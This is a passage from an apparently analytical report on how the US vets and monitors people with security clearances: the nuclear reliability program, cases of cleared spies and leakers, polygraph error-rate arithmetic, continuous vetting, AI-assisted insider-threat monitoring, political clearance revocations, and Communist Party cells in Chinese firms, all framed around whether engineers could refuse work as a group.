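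Both cases showed that certified people could share bad habits, though neither involved an attempt to use a weapon. After these and other problems, the Secretary of Defense ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces in 2014. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, says the reviewers found the reliability programs too complicated and said that constant inspections distracted units from judging their people. The department reduced its standards to nine essential elements, including observation by peers and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons. It also dropped a procedure for temporarily decertifying people as soon as damaging information arrived.

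The Air Force moved its guards into a separate program based on its rules for carrying firearms. At the end of 2016, that program covered 36,464 people, while the original program covered 10,603 across all the services. During the move, the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards who had earlier failed or lost certification and found 2,628 of them eligible again. Many of their earlier problems may have been temporary or minor.

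### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. President Nixon was then deep in the Watergate scandal. Hering later said he had assumed that some system of checks and balances would stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

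Accounts of his exact words differ. In both Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) and the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he asked whether the order was lawful. That version is harder to dismiss, because officers have a duty to disobey clearly illegal orders.

The Air Force removed Hering from the course and moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He appealed to a board of inquiry, where the Air Force argued that a launch officer had no need to know whether a launch order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him. He left the Air Force after more than 20 years of service and became a truck driver.

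The Air Force used need-to-know, which normally keeps secrets from spies, to keep Hering from asking whether his own orders were legitimate. It had a practical argument, since a crew with minutes to act cannot investigate the president's state of mind. But Hering had not refused an order, and he was still in training, so the Air Force could have given him other work. Because the Air Force's stated ground was his leadership, his case is better evidence of how the missile force treated doubt than of how commanders use the reliability program.

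### A valid order

The checks Hering had imagined did not exist. A US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without the consent of Congress, the Secretary of Defense or any officer. The president may consult advisers, then uses a personal code to prove his identity to military commanders, who send the order to the crews. The crews compare codes in the message with codes in their safes. This comparison can show that the order is authentic, but it does not test whether the order is wise.

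The two-person rule constrains the crews but gives no one else a say in the president's decision. The Dish's *The Forbidden Question* (2011) quotes the journalist Ron Rosenbaum's warning that a president acting alone could cause 70 million deaths within 25 minutes.

An objection would have a better chance higher up the chain of command. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if a nuclear order was illegal and would suggest lawful alternatives. An article from Air University, the Air Force's center for officer education, describes the integrity of senior leaders as reassuring, citing James Mattis, who resigned as Secretary of Defense over President Trump's policies. But Mattis resigned after two years in office, and a senior leader would have only minutes to respond to a launch order. A president could also dismiss a general who objected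 and give the order to the next in line.

### Safety and obedience

The reliability program makes it harder for a disturbed, reckless or hostile person to misuse a nuclear weapon. It may also remove people who would question an authorized launch. The rules permit this, since they require a positive attitude and let commanders remove anyone they have lost confidence in. How often this happens is unknown. The 10,100 people removed for poor attitude or lack of motivation may include some with moral objections, but the category would also cover people who were bored or careless. Many people with strong objections probably never apply.

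The military replies that the program is meant to ensure reliable obedience to lawful orders. The Defense Department's manual lists the effectiveness of nuclear weapons alongside their safety, security and control. A deterrent works only if adversaries believe that crews will carry out an order to retaliate. Officers can also argue on democratic grounds that the decision belongs to the elected president rather than to the lieutenants in the launch capsules. A crew that felt entitled to overrule the president might also launch against the president's wishes.

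This is a strong argument against giving crews a veto, but it does not address the concern of Hering, who had expected to find a check on the president. Such a check need not weaken the crews' obedience. In 2016 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a law that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Crews would still have to carry out every lawful order.

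## Cleared people who spied or leaked, and how well vetting predicts

The missile force watches its members every day, but in most clearance decisions an official must predict from a person's past how that person will handle secrets for years afterward. Cases of cleared people who later spied or leaked are one way to check these predictions, but the check is one-sided because nobody can list the spies whom vetting kept out.

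Spies and leakers also matter differently to a technical veto. A spy secretly helps another government while the project usually continues unchanged, but a leaker can expose the project to the public.

### Fuchs and Hall

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, fled to Britain in 1933 and received clearance for the British bomb project in 1941. He had been a Communist in Germany, and in 1942 he volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union, according to The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. He joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos in August 1944.

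British officials had received a German police report that Fuchs had campaigned for the Communist Party. The report was true, but the information came from the Gestapo, and a British chief constable reasonably thought it might be biased. Wartime need probably mattered as well. According to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on an independent researcher's blog, the ministry in charge of aircraft production was so desperate to beat Hitler that it had no qualms about recruiting a communist.

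The Americans relied on British vetting. Groves accepted an assurance that Britain had cleared every member of its delegation, and in 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission cleared Fuchs for another visit about two weeks after the British asked. VENONA, an American program that decoded Soviet intelligence messages, finally exposed him. By then he was a senior scientist at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. *What's the Context?* (2020), on the British government's history blog, reports that a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Britain then introduced much more intrusive vetting for atomic staff. Fuchs is a strong counterexample to Vannevar Bush's argument for keeping doubtful scientists inside a project.

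Theodore Hall was harder for any investigator to assess because he had hardly any past to examine. He was an 18-year-old Harvard physics student when he came to Los Alamos in January 1944. That autumn, on leave in New York, he offered information about the bomb to the Soviets. Decades later, he said he had feared what the United States might do after the war if it alone had the weapon. Joseph Rotblat, who also worked at Los Alamos, was troubled by the bomb's postwar purpose at about the same time, but he responded by resigning.

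VENONA exposed Hall too. The FBI questioned him in 1951, and he admitted nothing. Prosecutors never charged him, probably because a trial would have revealed that the United States could read Soviet messages. The public did not learn about him until the mid-1990s.

### Ames

The CIA accepted Aldrich Ames in 1967 for training as a case officer, someone who recruits and manages foreign agents. Police had already arrested him several times over alcohol-related incidents, and he had a low score on a psychological test, according to WETA's *DC's Spy Mailboxes* (2024). In 1985 he began selling secrets to Moscow, including the names of Soviet and Eastern European agents working for the United States and its allies. At least ten of those agents were killed or jailed.

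Ames at first wanted $50,000 to pay his debts, according to *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research center on personnel security. He later explained why the money had mattered to him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure."

Ames's superiors had plenty of later evidence. The CIA's inspector general described reports of his alcoholism, his sudden display of wealth and alleged violations of agency rules (Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames ignored, report says*). He passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. He stayed in place for more than eight years even though colleagues often mentioned him as a suspect (Deseret News' *CIA chief called too lenient in Ames case* (1994)). The FBI arrested him in February 1994. The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed a bureaucracy "excessively tolerant of serious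 personal and professional misconduct" (quoted in The Moscow Times' *Ames Case*).

The 1967 decision deserves little of the blame for this. Many young men with drinking arrests never betray anyone, and Ames did not start spying until 18 years later. The agency failed more seriously by doing so little with what it learned about him afterward.

### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden enlisted in the Army in 2004 and left after a training injury. He then worked on computer systems for the CIA and later for contractors to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Herbig traces Snowden's disillusion to what he saw in those jobs: the growth of secret surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the use of torture in interrogations, and drone strikes on individuals. In 2013 he gave journalists a huge archive of classified documents, and in June identified himself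 as their source.

A federal review after the leak criticized Snowden's 2011 reinvestigation as incomplete. Investigators had interviewed few people who knew him well. A better investigation might have found friction with an earlier supervisor, but records probably would not have revealed a growing objection to surveillance unless he had told someone about it.

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit and held a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 he shared classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, with friends in an online chat group, apparently to inform and impress them rather than to advance a cause. The documents spread to other sites, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

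Warning signs appeared both before and after he got the clearance. His high school had suspended him over remarks about guns and firebombs, and local police had refused him a gun permit because of them. His lawyers said the Air Force knew about the incident when it cleared him. In the unit, supervisors told him more than once to stop looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. Air Force inspectors concluded that some colleagues had deliberately withheld part of what they knew because they feared security officials would overreact. The inspectors thought full reports could have ended the leak months earlier.

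### PERSEREC's 209 spies

Five famous cases are a poor basis for generalizing, but PERSEREC has built a database from press reports, court papers and other open sources. Herbig's 2017 study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses between 1947 and 2015. Of these, 138 held a clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the clearance status of nine is unknown. Many of the 62 relied on an accomplice with access or on what they remembered from an earlier job.

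The table groups people by when they began. It gives each person's only or main motive.

| | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held no clearance | 12 (18%) | 21 (28%) | 29 (43%) |
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (64%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (36%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (18%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Wish to please someone | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) |
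| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 6 (9%) | 2 (3%) | 1 (1%) |

Money as a motive peaked in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and failed. After 1990, almost as many people acted mainly from loyalty to another country or cause as for money. Part of that change comes from which cases were counted. As prosecutors brought more cases over leaks, illegal exports and unregistered work for foreign governments, PERSEREC added them to a database that had consisted almost entirely of traditional spying. Coders also had to judge people's motives, often from what they said after their arrest.

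The share of spies who spied for five years or more fell from 37 percent in the first group to 18 percent in the last, which Herbig finds heartening. But a person who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and the data omit anyone still undiscovered. Marta Velazquez, for example, began spying for Cuba in 1983 but did not become publicly known until 2013.

Few spies seem to have sought their jobs to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, concluded that "very few" people apply for access with that intention, though they gave no count. A separate government project, Slammer, interviewed 30 imprisoned spies at length. Fischer's *Espionage*, an article for the Defense Department's security training institute, reports that none of them had entered a position of trust intending to spy. All 30 had agreed to talk,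 and any who had planned to spy from the start would have had reason to deny it.

The exceptions did great harm. Velazquez recruited a fellow graduate student, Ana Montes, for Cuba in 1984, and both trained there the next year. Montes became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency and spied for 17 years. Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA for 25 days in the summer of 2022 and seems to have taken the job to steal documents and pay off his debts, according to emptywheel's *Jareh Dalke*, a journalist's reading of the FBI affidavit. Vetting missed all three, although it should work best against people who already intend to spy when they are investigated. Herbig and Wiskoff counted at least six Americans who obtained or kept a clearance while already spying.

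They also looked for the warning signs that adjudicators use. About 80 percent of the 150 spies then in the database had at least one. Foreign attachments were the most common, at 44 percent, followed by debts that made the spies willing to sell secrets, at 39 percent. About 27 percent drank heavily, and the same share used illegal drugs. Another sign, found in 27 percent, was a crisis such as a divorce or a death in the months before they began spying.

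Herbig and Wiskoff were right not to treat these numbers as a profile of a spy, because they had no matching figures for cleared people who never spied, many of whom also have debts, foreign relatives and bad years. A sign that is common among spies helps to find them only if it is much less common among everyone else. Even then, spies are hard to identify because they are so rare.

### Ten spies among 10,000 people

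The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains this second problem with a worked example. The council, which advises the US government on science, had been asked whether polygraphs were accurate enough to screen employees at places such as the nuclear weapons laboratories. Its committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the research supports.

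Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and examiners set the test to catch 80 percent of them. The test catches eight spies, but it also flags about 16 percent of the 9,990 honest employees, or about 1,598 people. Of the 1,606 people who fail, only about one in 200 is a spy. The examiners could choose a stricter threshold for failing people, which would flag only 39 honest employees, but the test would then catch only two of the ten spies.

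The problem is worse at realistic rates of spying. Herbig and Wiskoff found that the number of known active American spies peaked at 35 in 1985, when the Defense Department had 4.3 million cleared people. As a rough illustration, suppose all 35 were among them and nobody else was spying. The first setting would catch 28 spies and flag about 688,000 loyal people, or nearly 25,000 for every spy caught.

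The committee concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees. If they use it at all, a failed test should lead to further investigation and never be the basis for action against the employee. The committee also warned that false alarms, and the fear of them, could lead agencies to lose highly skilled people. Nobody knows the error rates of background checks, but the arithmetic applies to any imperfect search for something so rare.

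### The same error rates applied to refusal

Unwillingness to do a particular task may be far more common than spying. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 of 10,000 candidates would refuse some task, and that an employer tests for this with the same error rates as the polygraph in the first setting and rejects everyone who fails.

The test catches 80 percent of the 3,000 refusers, which leaves 600. It wrongly flags 16 percent of the 7,000 willing candidates, which leaves 5,880. Refusers now make up 600 of the remaining 6,480 people, or about 9 percent, down from 30 percent.

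| | 10 spies in 10,000 | 3,000 refusers in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 8 | 2,400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,598 | 1,120 |
| Share of flagged people who have the trait | 0.5% | 68% |
| Share of everyone with the trait before screening | 0.1% | 30% |
| Share of remaining people with the trait | 0.02% | 9% |

The test removes four-fifths of each group, but the share of rejections that are mistaken differs. An agency looking for spies would have to reject 200 people for every spy it caught, while more than two-thirds of the people this employer rejects would have refused.

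The effect on small teams is larger still. If the employer picks ten people at random from the original candidates, the chance that none of them would refuse is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. After screening, it is about 0.907 to the tenth power, or 38 percent. The average team goes from three refusers, who could support one another, to about one. A test that is poor at finding rare spies can therefore still greatly change the make-up of a workforce.

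The stricter setting has much less effect because it catches only a fifth of the refusers. They still make up about 26 percent of those who remain, so a team of ten drawn from that group has a 5 percent chance of including no refusers.

These numbers depend on three assumptions, the first of which is that an employer can detect willingness. No one has shown that any test can predict a future refusal this accurately, and the council found the evidence weak even for detecting lies about a specific past event. An employer might do better by asking candidates directly, as the Air Force reportedly did when it had missile trainees promise in writing to launch. But candidates who want the job can lie, and those who have never faced the task may not know what they would do.

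Willingness must also be stable. If 5 percent of the willing staff changed their minds each year after the screening, and nobody changed back or left, refusers would again make up 30 percent of the workforce in about five years.

The example also assumes that people act independently of one another, as the earlier calculation about launch crews did. Members of real teams often share a university, a profession or a manager, so refusers may be clustered in some teams and absent from others. Refusers may also persuade their colleagues, in which case removing one refuser prevents more than one refusal. Finally, the example assumes that the employer can do without 3,520 candidates. A weapons laboratory often cannot, which is why Groves made an exception for Oppenheimer.

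### People who change their minds

The assumption of stability fits the known leakers poorly. Herbig examined seven people the government prosecuted for leaks. By her account, five of them had objected to a policy or action they saw at work, so they could not have mentioned the objection in an interview before starting the job.

One of the five, Matthew Diaz, was a Navy lawyer who believed the government was treating the detainees at Guantánamo Bay unfairly and illegally. He anonymously mailed a classified list of them. In 2007, a court-martial sentenced him to six months in prison and a discharge. At his sentencing, Diaz admitted that he could have objected in other ways and said he was ashamed of acting anonymously. He did not retract his view of the detainees' treatment.

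Some people even tell their superiors that they have changed. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin in 1983, was distressed about being gay in a service hostile to gay people. He told his supervisors that he no longer wanted the job and asked them to take away his clearance. They sent him to counseling instead, partly because he would have been hard to replace. He then began spying for East Germany and continued for years.

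Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that agencies should focus less on new applicants and more on people who already have access, an idea that later led to continuous monitoring. Such monitoring may catch debts, arrests and unexplained wealth, but a change of conscience usually leaves no such record.

Screening also protects less well against exposure than against refusal, because one person acting alone can cause exposure. If each of the 6,480 people who remain in the illustration had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would leak that year would be about 48 percent.

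Snowden is the clearest example of how much one person can reveal. Need-to-know rules kept most NSA staff from learning about each other's programs, and those who did know could not lawfully debate them in public. After he exposed the agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, a federal appeals court ruled the collection illegal in 2015, and Congress ended it. This would have been hard to achieve through internal protest, because a secret court had been approving the collection for years.

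But Snowden also revealed spying on foreign governments and the NSA's tracking of Chinese hackers. Critics say his leaks led terrorist groups to change how they communicated. A group of employees might have debated what the public needed to know and held some of the material back. A leaker working alone can skip that debate, which leaves colleagues who would have supported a narrower disclosure with no say.

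### Deterrence and the people who never apply

Defenders of vetting can fairly reply, as defenders of Truman's program did, that lists of caught spies leave out the people vetting deterred. Someone with large debts and a grudge may never apply for a clearance after hearing about the questions, and someone already cleared may decide not to sell secrets for fear of the next polygraph. PERSEREC's database will include neither of them, nor any rejected applicant who would have become a spy. Vetting could therefore look useless in the database even if it prevented most espionage.

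The National Research Council's committee thought that polygraph screening probably deters some violations, draws out admissions and discourages some risky applicants. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. The committee also found no direct scientific evidence on how useful the test is in practice, so the size of the benefits is unknown. To measure them, agencies would have to clear some people without the usual checks and see what they did, which no agency is likely to try.

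Because of the same gap, the data also omit any engineers who take other jobs because they dislike intrusive questions or expect to be asked to build something objectionable. If many do this, a secret project will draw its workforce from people more willing to do such work than the profession as a whole, even before vetting begins.

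## Continuous monitoring of people who hold US clearances

The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances about every ten. Between checks, it relied mostly on staff to report their own and their colleagues' arrests, debts and foreign contacts. Someone who got into trouble a year after passing a check could keep full access for years before an investigator asked about it.

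Two newer systems fill this gap. Continuous vetting searches outside records, such as arrests and debts, for everyone who holds a clearance. Insider-threat programs record what people do on their work computers. Insider-threat programs matter more to a collective veto because they cover the networks that staff on a classified project use to write to each other.

### From reinvestigations to alerts

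Continuous vetting is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which makes about 85 percent of the government's clearance decisions, runs most of the checks. *Continuous Evaluation Records* (2024), a legal notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the sources that computers check a person's details against: government databases on finances, crime, terrorism and foreign travel, commercial records of court cases and taxes, and credit reports. The notice exempts the system's records from parts of the Privacy Act, so people may be unable to see or correct their own.

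A worrying match produces an alert. DCSA first decides whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. Route Fifty's *DOD launches 'continuous vetting'* (2021) reported, when the system was new, that human analysts sorted out false matches. Investigators then gather facts, and an adjudicator makes the decision. The agency may help the person resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

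DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee the reform. Contractor employees must still complete a questionnaire every five years, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for cleared workers.

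### More people and more alerts

DCSA continuously vetted about 4.18 million people in fiscal year 2025, according to its fact sheet *Personnel Vetting* (2025). They include everyone in a national security position. The government is now enrolling people whose jobs carry public trust but involve no secrets. By June 2026 it had enrolled 54 percent of them, twice the share nine months earlier, and it plans to add people in low-risk jobs by September 2028.

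The number of alerts has grown too, though the agencies count them differently. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026) gave GAO's figures to Congress. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported figures that the Department of Homeland Security gave to an advisory committee. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* counts alerts that needed further investigation.

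| Source | Count | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czyz | Alerts needing review | Each quarter of fiscal 2023 | About 30,000 |
| Czyz | Alerts needing review | April to June 2025 | Over 100,000 |
| Jamison | Alerts handled by Homeland Security alone | One quarter of 2026 | Over 500,000 |
| Performance Accountability Council | Pending investigations of alerts | Start and end of April to June 2026 | 9,000, then 27,000 |

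Homeland Security's alert count is five times what GAO counted across the whole government, probably because the department includes minor matches that the other figures leave out. It rated 92 percent of its alerts low-risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000 in three months, high-risk. Its reviews took an average of 13 days.

According to a calculation in the job board's post, in late 2025 the system produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 cleared engineers would have about 45 alerts a year. The agencies have not published how many alerts were mistaken, how many led to a revoked clearance, or how many people who later did harm had never triggered one.

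An unresolved alert can affect someone's career before anyone decides what it means. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor ManTech, told the advisory committee in September 2026 that open alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reported an inspector general's finding of such inaction, though Homeland Security denied that these employees had gone for years without proper vetting.

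The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, expected to finish the computer system behind the reform in 2019 and now aims for 2027. It plans to shut down the old systems a year later. It spent $2.4 billion on the new and old systems through fiscal 2024 and projects another $2.2 billion through 2031. Czyz found the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. Justin Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, told Congress that poor leadership and oversight had "allowed DCSA to fail" (Overbaugh (2026), in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*).

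The reform may nevertheless weaken the leverage that cleared specialists have from being slow to replace. In early 2025, agencies took an average of 206 days to process the fastest 90 percent of new Top Secret clearances. A year later, the Performance Accountability Council put the figure for high-risk cases, which include these clearances, at 148 days. GAO has warned that such timeliness data are not very reliable. Most new staff can also start work after a preliminary check, so a manager facing a walkout would often not have to wait for the full process.

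### Watching behavior at work

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in 2011, after the Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of government documents. The order required agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programs, and minimum standards issued the next year required them to monitor users' activity on those networks. The 2014 national technical directive for this monitoring covers keystrokes, screen captures and the full content of email and chat.

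The Department of Defense's *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024) requires each military service and defense agency to have a hub that combines information from different sources. Besides computer activity, these sources can include payroll and disciplinary files, suspensions, and requests for permission to do outside work. The rules cover anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to the department's information, networks or facilities.

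Analysts look for two kinds of warning sign, which the Army calls technical and behavioral indicators (Ramsaran, 2025, *Army, CECOM emphasize vigilance during National Insider Threat Awareness Month*). A large download at night would be a technical indicator, and a growing grievance against a supervisor might be a behavioral one. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported that some programs also look for signs of mental strain or suicidal thoughts so that they can offer help.

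When someone's behavior meets a reporting threshold, the hub refers the case to a central office at DCSA. That office analyzes the case and recommends a response, which the hub carries out, according to DCSA's *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*. The hubs also work with counterintelligence, police and human resources staff, so a pattern in a log can lead to counseling, a clearance review or a criminal case.

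There is a good security argument for this monitoring, because logs do not depend on colleagues' willingness to report, which was lacking in Jack Teixeira's case. But insiders can avoid leaving a digital trail. Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's own insider-threat division, copied secrets onto a notepad by hand, according to prosecutors. The FBI learned from a tip that he had offered them to a foreign government and set up a dead drop to intercept them. He had allegedly become disgruntled with the Trump administration, and pleaded guilty in August 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info*).

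Cases like Laatsch's give security officers a reason to pay attention to political anger. But most angry employees never betray anything, and the Defense Department's rules require its programs to respect whistleblower protections, privacy and civil liberties. Security officers should therefore not open a case on an engineer for taking a complaint to an inspector general. The monitoring software may still record the engineer writing that complaint on a work computer, and the engineer has to trust that nobody will misuse the record.

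### What AI does so far

The automation already in wide use is fairly simple. Computers match names against databases, and a service called eVetting automatically decides the less complex cases. The Performance Accountability Council reports that 39 agencies use it, out of a target of 68.

Activity monitoring with some behavioral analysis is also in use. The Marine Corps has a tool that combines both with case management, according to a 2026 contract notice, *Insider Threat Monitoring Tool*. The Department of Justice advertises a similar service to other agencies in *Insider Threat Monitoring and Analytics*.

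DCSA's use of newer AI seems to be at an earlier stage. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official as saying in June 2026 that the agency was "trying to use AI" to make "little tiny decisions" in background checks before passing them to a human. MeriTalk reported that James Shappell, who runs DCSA's insider-threat center, said in an August 2025 talk that it was using AI to find risks earlier while keeping people involved in the decisions. The talk's agenda, INSA's *Coffee & Conversation with James Shappell* (2025), lists "AI-driven risk scoring" as a topic, which is weak evidence that anyone was relying on such scores.

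Most claims about AI predicting betrayal come from contractors and researchers. An employee of the contractor GDIT told MeriTalk that agencies want to spot trouble before a leak. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) says AI could watch nuclear facilities around the clock and notice patterns that people miss, but it also warns of misuse and unfairness. INSA, an association of intelligence agencies and contractors, cautions that the models may reinforce biases or give inconsistent results, and that intrusive monitoring can damage morale.

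None of these organizations has published a measured error rate for AI in monitoring cleared staff. No US agency appears to have confirmed that it uses language models to read all of its cleared employees' messages.

### When reading messages becomes cheap

An agency could nevertheless do this at low cost. Suppose 100,000 employees each write 40 messages a day, averaging 50 words. If human readers spend ten seconds on each of the 4 million messages, the agency needs about 11,100 hours of reading a day, or nearly 1,400 full-time readers, which costs about $556,000 a day at $50 an hour. If a language model can process a million words for $1, processing the same messages costs $200 a day.

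People would still have to check the messages the model flags. If it flags 1 percent of messages and each takes a minute to review, the agency needs about 83 reviewers. It could use fewer if the model ranked employees and reviewers checked only those at the top of the list.

When reading messages took a lot of labor, agencies had good reason to read only those of people they already suspected of theft or spying. Some evidence suggests that labor was the limit. According to the ClearanceJobs Blog, agencies have long had the authority to collect cleared people's public social media posts, but most have avoided doing so, partly because they lack the staff and expertise to review them. If reading took little labor, an agency could also search everyone's messages for attitudes, such as doubts about a program, sympathy for a colleague who quit, or plans to write a joint letter. This is an inference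 from the labor required, not a documented practice.

If an agency searched its staff's communications for signs of disagreement, it would weaken a collective veto mainly by making it harder for staff to confer. Unlike engineers on ordinary projects, those on a classified project cannot lawfully discuss its details on their own phones. They must either talk in person in a secure room or write on a network that their employer monitors. As with screening applicants for willingness, even an inaccurate model could be useful to the agency, because disagreement is far more common than spying. Staff who expected such a search might stop writing about their doubts, which would hinder a veto about as much as catching them would.

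Two episodes from 2025 suggest that officials are willing to act on what employees write. In February Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered agencies to dismiss more than 100 intelligence employees and revoke their clearances over sexually explicit conversations on an NSA chat system. She called the chats an egregious violation of trust. Critics noted that many of the conversations were about gender transition and took place in groups for gay and transgender staff. A conservative journalist had obtained the logs from NSA employees and published them, so automated monitoring did not uncover the chats.

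In April Reuters reported that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had been told that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in staff communications. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. If the managers' account was right, this would be a documented case of monitoring staff for their attitudes, though most of the agency's employees do not hold clearances.

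### Clearances and the president's critics

The administration has also openly used clearances against people who opposed the president. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former intelligence officials, nearly all of whom had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In his order, he accused them of using the prestige of the intelligence agencies to influence an election. Most had retired, so the revocations had limited practical effect.

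The next targets included people in technical jobs. In an April 2025 memorandum, Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the government's cybersecurity agency and had publicly rejected Trump's claims that the 2020 election was rigged. Trump accused Krebs of abusing that office to censor conservatives. He also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked, until officials had reviewed them. The company said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances. Krebs resigned within about a week, saying he would fight the matter on his own.

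The suspensions at SentinelOne directly threaten collective action, because the employees had done nothing except work for the same company as a critic. An employer that depends on government contracts could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to hire critics.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, accusing them of politicizing or leaking intelligence. Her memorandum gave no evidence against any individual. The list included Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the NSA and one of its leading AI experts, according to press reports. He had worked on intelligence about Russian interference in the 2016 election. The government had known about that work for years, so a newly discovered security risk is a less likely reason for revoking his clearance, though officials may have had evidence they did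 not publish.

Trump's orders against law firms produced the clearest court rulings. In early 2025 he directed agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several large firms, restrict their access to federal buildings and review their clients' government contracts. The orders accused the firms of damaging elections or national security and of discriminating in hiring. Critics said he was punishing the firms for representing his opponents. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and four federal judges ruled for them that year. The government appealed. Nine other firms promised free legal work worth a combined total of nearly $1 billion to avoid such orders or have them lifted.

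Courts ruled against these orders even though the *Egan* decision keeps judges from second-guessing individual clearance denials. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell stressed that the government had suspended clearances across a whole firm without assessing anyone in it. Her reasoning would help the staff of a company in SentinelOne's position more than it would help a single engineer whose agency follows the usual steps and cites one of the usual grounds.

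### Leak hunts and polygraphs

In 2025, several agencies began giving polygraph tests to find leakers. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, defended them as a way to catch people who had endangered officers by revealing immigration raids. In March, the defense secretary's chief of staff announced that a search for leaks at the Pentagon would include polygraphs. The Washington Post later reported that the White House had stopped the Pentagon tests after a political appointee complained.

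The FBI said it was using polygraphs because particular leaks had threatened its security. But in July *The New York Times* reported that examiners had asked some employees whether they had said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel. An employee who had complained about him to a friend at work but leaked nothing would have to admit the complaint or risk failing the test. The National Research Council found that polygraphs are too inaccurate to identify leakers reliably.

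A case at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Krebs's former agency, shows how a security check can hurt the staff who arrange it. Politico reported in December 2025 that the agency's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had failed a polygraph that summer while seeking access to highly sensitive intelligence. The Department of Homeland Security said that the test was unsanctioned and that staff had misled Gottumukkala about the need for it. The department suspended at least six career employees' access to classified information and put them on leave while it investigated them.

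## Communist Party organizations and secrecy rules in Chinese technology companies

The US government watches cleared staff mainly through outside records and their work computers. In China, the ruling Communist Party also has party organizations, or party cells, inside most large companies, including private ones that do no secret work. These are branches or committees of the employees who are party members. Separate secrecy laws work somewhat like a clearance system, and since 2025 officials have reportedly limited foreign travel by leading AI researchers. The party cells, secrecy laws and travel limits could make it harder for engineers to refuse work as a group, but there is very little public record of Chinese engineers trying to.

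### Inside a party organization

The party's constitution calls for a party organization wherever three or more full members work. A company with a handful of members has a single branch, and one with more than a hundred usually has a committee with branches under it. Party rules require each branch to convene all its members about once a quarter and its leaders about once a month. The secretary, who runs the organization, often also has a management job in the company.

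China's Company Law has mentioned party organizations since its first version took effect in 1994. Article 18 of the current *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) bases their activities on the party's constitution and requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for them. Companies also pay the organizations' running costs.

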